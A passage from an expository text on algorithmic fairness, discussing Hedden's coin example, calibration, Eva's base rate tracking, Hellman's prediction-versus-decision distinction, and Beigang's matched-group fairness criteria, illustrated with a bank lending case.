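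This reply shows that calibration is too weak to be the only test, but it does not restore equality of opportunity as a necessary condition. Even if labels based on other people's coins were equally informative in both rooms, the rates could still differ because the rooms had different mixes of coins. Benjamin Eva's *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* (2022) proposes a condition beyond calibration, that differences between groups in average scores should match differences in their actual rates. The coarse labels pass that test too, since the average score and the share of heads are 50% in both rooms.

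Another reply is that predictions and decisions raise different questions of fairness. Before Hedden's article appeared, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that predictive parity concerns what to believe about people, while error rates bear on how to treat them. She regards a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a sign of possible unfairness, though not proof. The bank does not show this sign, because its ratio is the same in both groups.

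Fabian Beigang separates the two questions more fully in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2022). A prediction should be free of systematic errors about a group, and a decision should distribute goods justly. Hedden's case has no goods to distribute, but suppose that everyone with a prediction of heads receives a loan. A person in room 0 whose coin will land heads has a 40% risk of not getting one, twice the risk in room 1. There is still nothing wrong with the predictor, but the lender now has to explain why people in room 0 should bear the higher risk. The lower reliability of their coins may be a good enough explanation if the coins came from a fair draw, but it is a poor one if an earlier lender had taken the best coins out of room 0.

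In *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023), Beigang proposes keeping equalized odds and predictive parity but applying them to matched groups, whose members are alike in the features that properly bear on the outcome. In Hedden's case, people with identical coins get identical predictions, so the gap disappears. The difficulty for a lender is deciding which features to match on. If the bank matches applicants by income, it treats a difference in income as a legitimate reason for unequal loans. If group 0 earns less because employers discriminated against it, matching by income removes the effect of that discrimination from the comparison.
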